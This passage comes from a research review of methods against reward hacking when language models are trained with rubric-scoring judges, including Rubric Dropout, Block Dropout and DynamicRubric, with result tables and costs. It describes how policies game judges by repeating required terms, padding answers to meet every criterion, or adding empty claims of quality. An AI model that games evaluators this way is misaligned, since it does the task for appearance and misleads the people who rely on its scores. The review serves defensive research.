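Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism. The same arithmetic applies to a criterion that deserves its large weight, so an answer that stands out only because it gives the right dose also has an unsteady lead. The researchers mention a version that would never drop certain criteria, but they did not test it.

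### Dropping near-duplicates together

Many rubrics have several criteria for the same thing. One medical rubric in the training data has 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of them concern how rare it becomes in older children. Another requires two names for the condition to appear at least twice each, which a policy could satisfy by repeating itself.

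If three criteria reward the same trick and each is dropped independently half the time, at least one still rewards it 87.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a unit, so the shared requirement disappears half the time.

In the main comparisons, this scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately. The benefit depends on how well similar wording indicates redundancy. Criteria can overlap in meaning while sharing few words, or share a topic but require different things.

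### Smaller losses, not higher peaks

The next table shows how much dropout helped. The scores come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, and are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Qwen3 model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
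| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| ResearchQA | 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ResearchQA | 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| ResearchQA | 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The largest gains from dropout are 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The reward on the training prompts hardly changed, so dropout did not work just by slowing the policy's learning. The weaker training judge also gave less false credit. Dropping half the criteria lowered the share that only this judge accepted from 43.4% to 34.7% for the largest model's science answers at step 600.

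The 3-point gain is uncertain because a repeat run with the same settings did not reproduce it. The gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter model, the only case for which the researchers repeated a dropout run. The run in the table averaged 26.2%, but the repeat averaged 23.1%, about the same as no dropout. Block Dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout in the first pair of runs, at 25.1%, but higher in the second. Nearly every other figure comes from a single run, so gains of 1 or 2 points could be chance. The ResearchQA gains for the largest model are harder to dismiss as chance, because both levels of dropout raised the score by more than 6 points.

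Dropout also didn't stop the decline. On ResearchQA, the largest model without dropout lost 21.5 points between its best score, near step 200, and step 600. It lost 18.0 points with 30% of criteria dropped and 16.4 with 50%. The best scores were close, at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with half the criteria dropped. A developer who stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have had a model about 10 points better than the late average with dropout. But stopping at the right moment requires some sign that the peak has passed, and dropout reduces the number of points lost by stopping late.

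Two other results suggest how dropout should work. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score by half a point compared with removing none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. A slightly simplified version of POW3R, which instead gives more weight to criteria that separate the answers in a group, scored 1.2 points lower than no intervention. Yang, Guo and colleagues suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to game.

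### Rubrics that change with the policy

Dropout varies which criteria are selected but never adds any, whereas other methods write new criteria as the policy's answers change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe two such methods. Online Rubrics Elicitation (2025) derives new criteria by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. EvoRubrics (2026) updates a rubric generator together with the policy within each training step.

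*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) addresses the problem of tied scores, which become more common as a policy's answers all come to satisfy broad criteria such as clarity. A rubric generator takes the prompt and a set of the policy's current answers, then writes yes/no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A separate judge, which doesn't change during training, applies these criteria. Training alternates between improving the generator and improving the policy.

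Part of the generator's own reward measures how well its criteria separate the answers:

(w₁p₁(1 − p₁) + … + wₖpₖ(1 − pₖ)) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here pⱼ is the share of answers that meet criterion j, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. A criterion contributes the most, 0.25 times its weight, when half the answers meet it, and nothing when all or none of them do.

The generator earns a second reward for writing criteria that correctly order another set of answers whose ranking is already known. It doesn't see those answers when it writes the criteria. Without this second reward, it could be rewarded for a criterion that separates answers by whether they contain a bullet point. Reversing every verdict would also leave the reward for separation unchanged, even though it would rank the answers backwards.

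With models of about 8 billion parameters, this method trained better policies than a 70-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rubrics written by a 235-billion-parameter model. Tencent uses a model trained this way to answer every query in WeChat Search's AI answering service, which handles tens of millions a day. In trials against the previous model, people searched more and spent longer on the service. These results suggest the product is useful, but they don't measure gaming, and people might also spend longer because the answers are longer.

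The separation reward also gives the generator little incentive to penalize a trick once every answer uses it. If every answer in the set ends with the same empty claim of quality, a criterion against such claims would fail them all. The generator would get no separation reward for that criterion, and the criterion would not affect the policy's advantages in GRPO either. The method can still catch a trick earlier, while only some answers use it. Comparing the policy's answers with reference answers, as Online Rubrics Elicitation does, should reveal even a universal trick, as long as the reference answers don't contain it.

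### Learning from a rubric without a judge

A policy could also learn from a rubric without a judge in the training loop, so it would have no judge's errors to exploit. The developer would show it the rubric, have it write an answer, and then train it to produce that answer from the prompt alone. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output.

The policy would have something to learn from self-distillation, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that the untrained model scored far higher on medical questions when it could see the rubric. But the reference judges scored those answers with the same rubric. An answer padded to cover every item would score well, and self-distillation would teach the policy to pad.

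The closest evidence in favour comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where a model learned to imitate the highest-scoring of six existing answers to each prompt. This made its medical advice more appropriate, whereas reinforcement learning on a weighted sum made it less appropriate. A judge had picked the answers, but the model had no chance to search for new ways to raise the judge's scores.

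### What the remedies cost

The remedies differ greatly in how much work they add and in how far researchers have tested them.

| Remedy | Added work | Models trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing general criteria (*PReMISE*) | 500 attacks per criterion, plus rounds of editing and checking | None |
| Attack and repair for each prompt (*Rubric Armor*) | Up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt, before training | 3 to 7 billion parameters |
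| Program checks | A set of checking programs, and a judge trained on about 18,000 examples | 30 billion parameters, image questions only |
| Rubric Dropout | Almost none | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Block Dropout | One grouping of the criteria before training | 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |
| DynamicRubric | A second model to train, and new criteria for each set of answers | About 8 billion parameters |

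Rubric Dropout needs the least compute because the judge still marks every criterion in a single call and the reward calculation leaves out some of the verdicts. Attack and repair needs far more compute per prompt, but developers run it only once and can reuse the rubrics. It also stops early for more than half of the prompts, after three rounds without an accepted change. DynamicRubric needs extra compute throughout training.

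The evidence for every remedy in the table comes from its developers, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues, an outside group, also tested the method of refining rubrics on strong answers. It beat rubrics written in one pass but lost much of its advantage when the benchmarks corrected for length. Most of the training experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well the remedies would work on larger ones.
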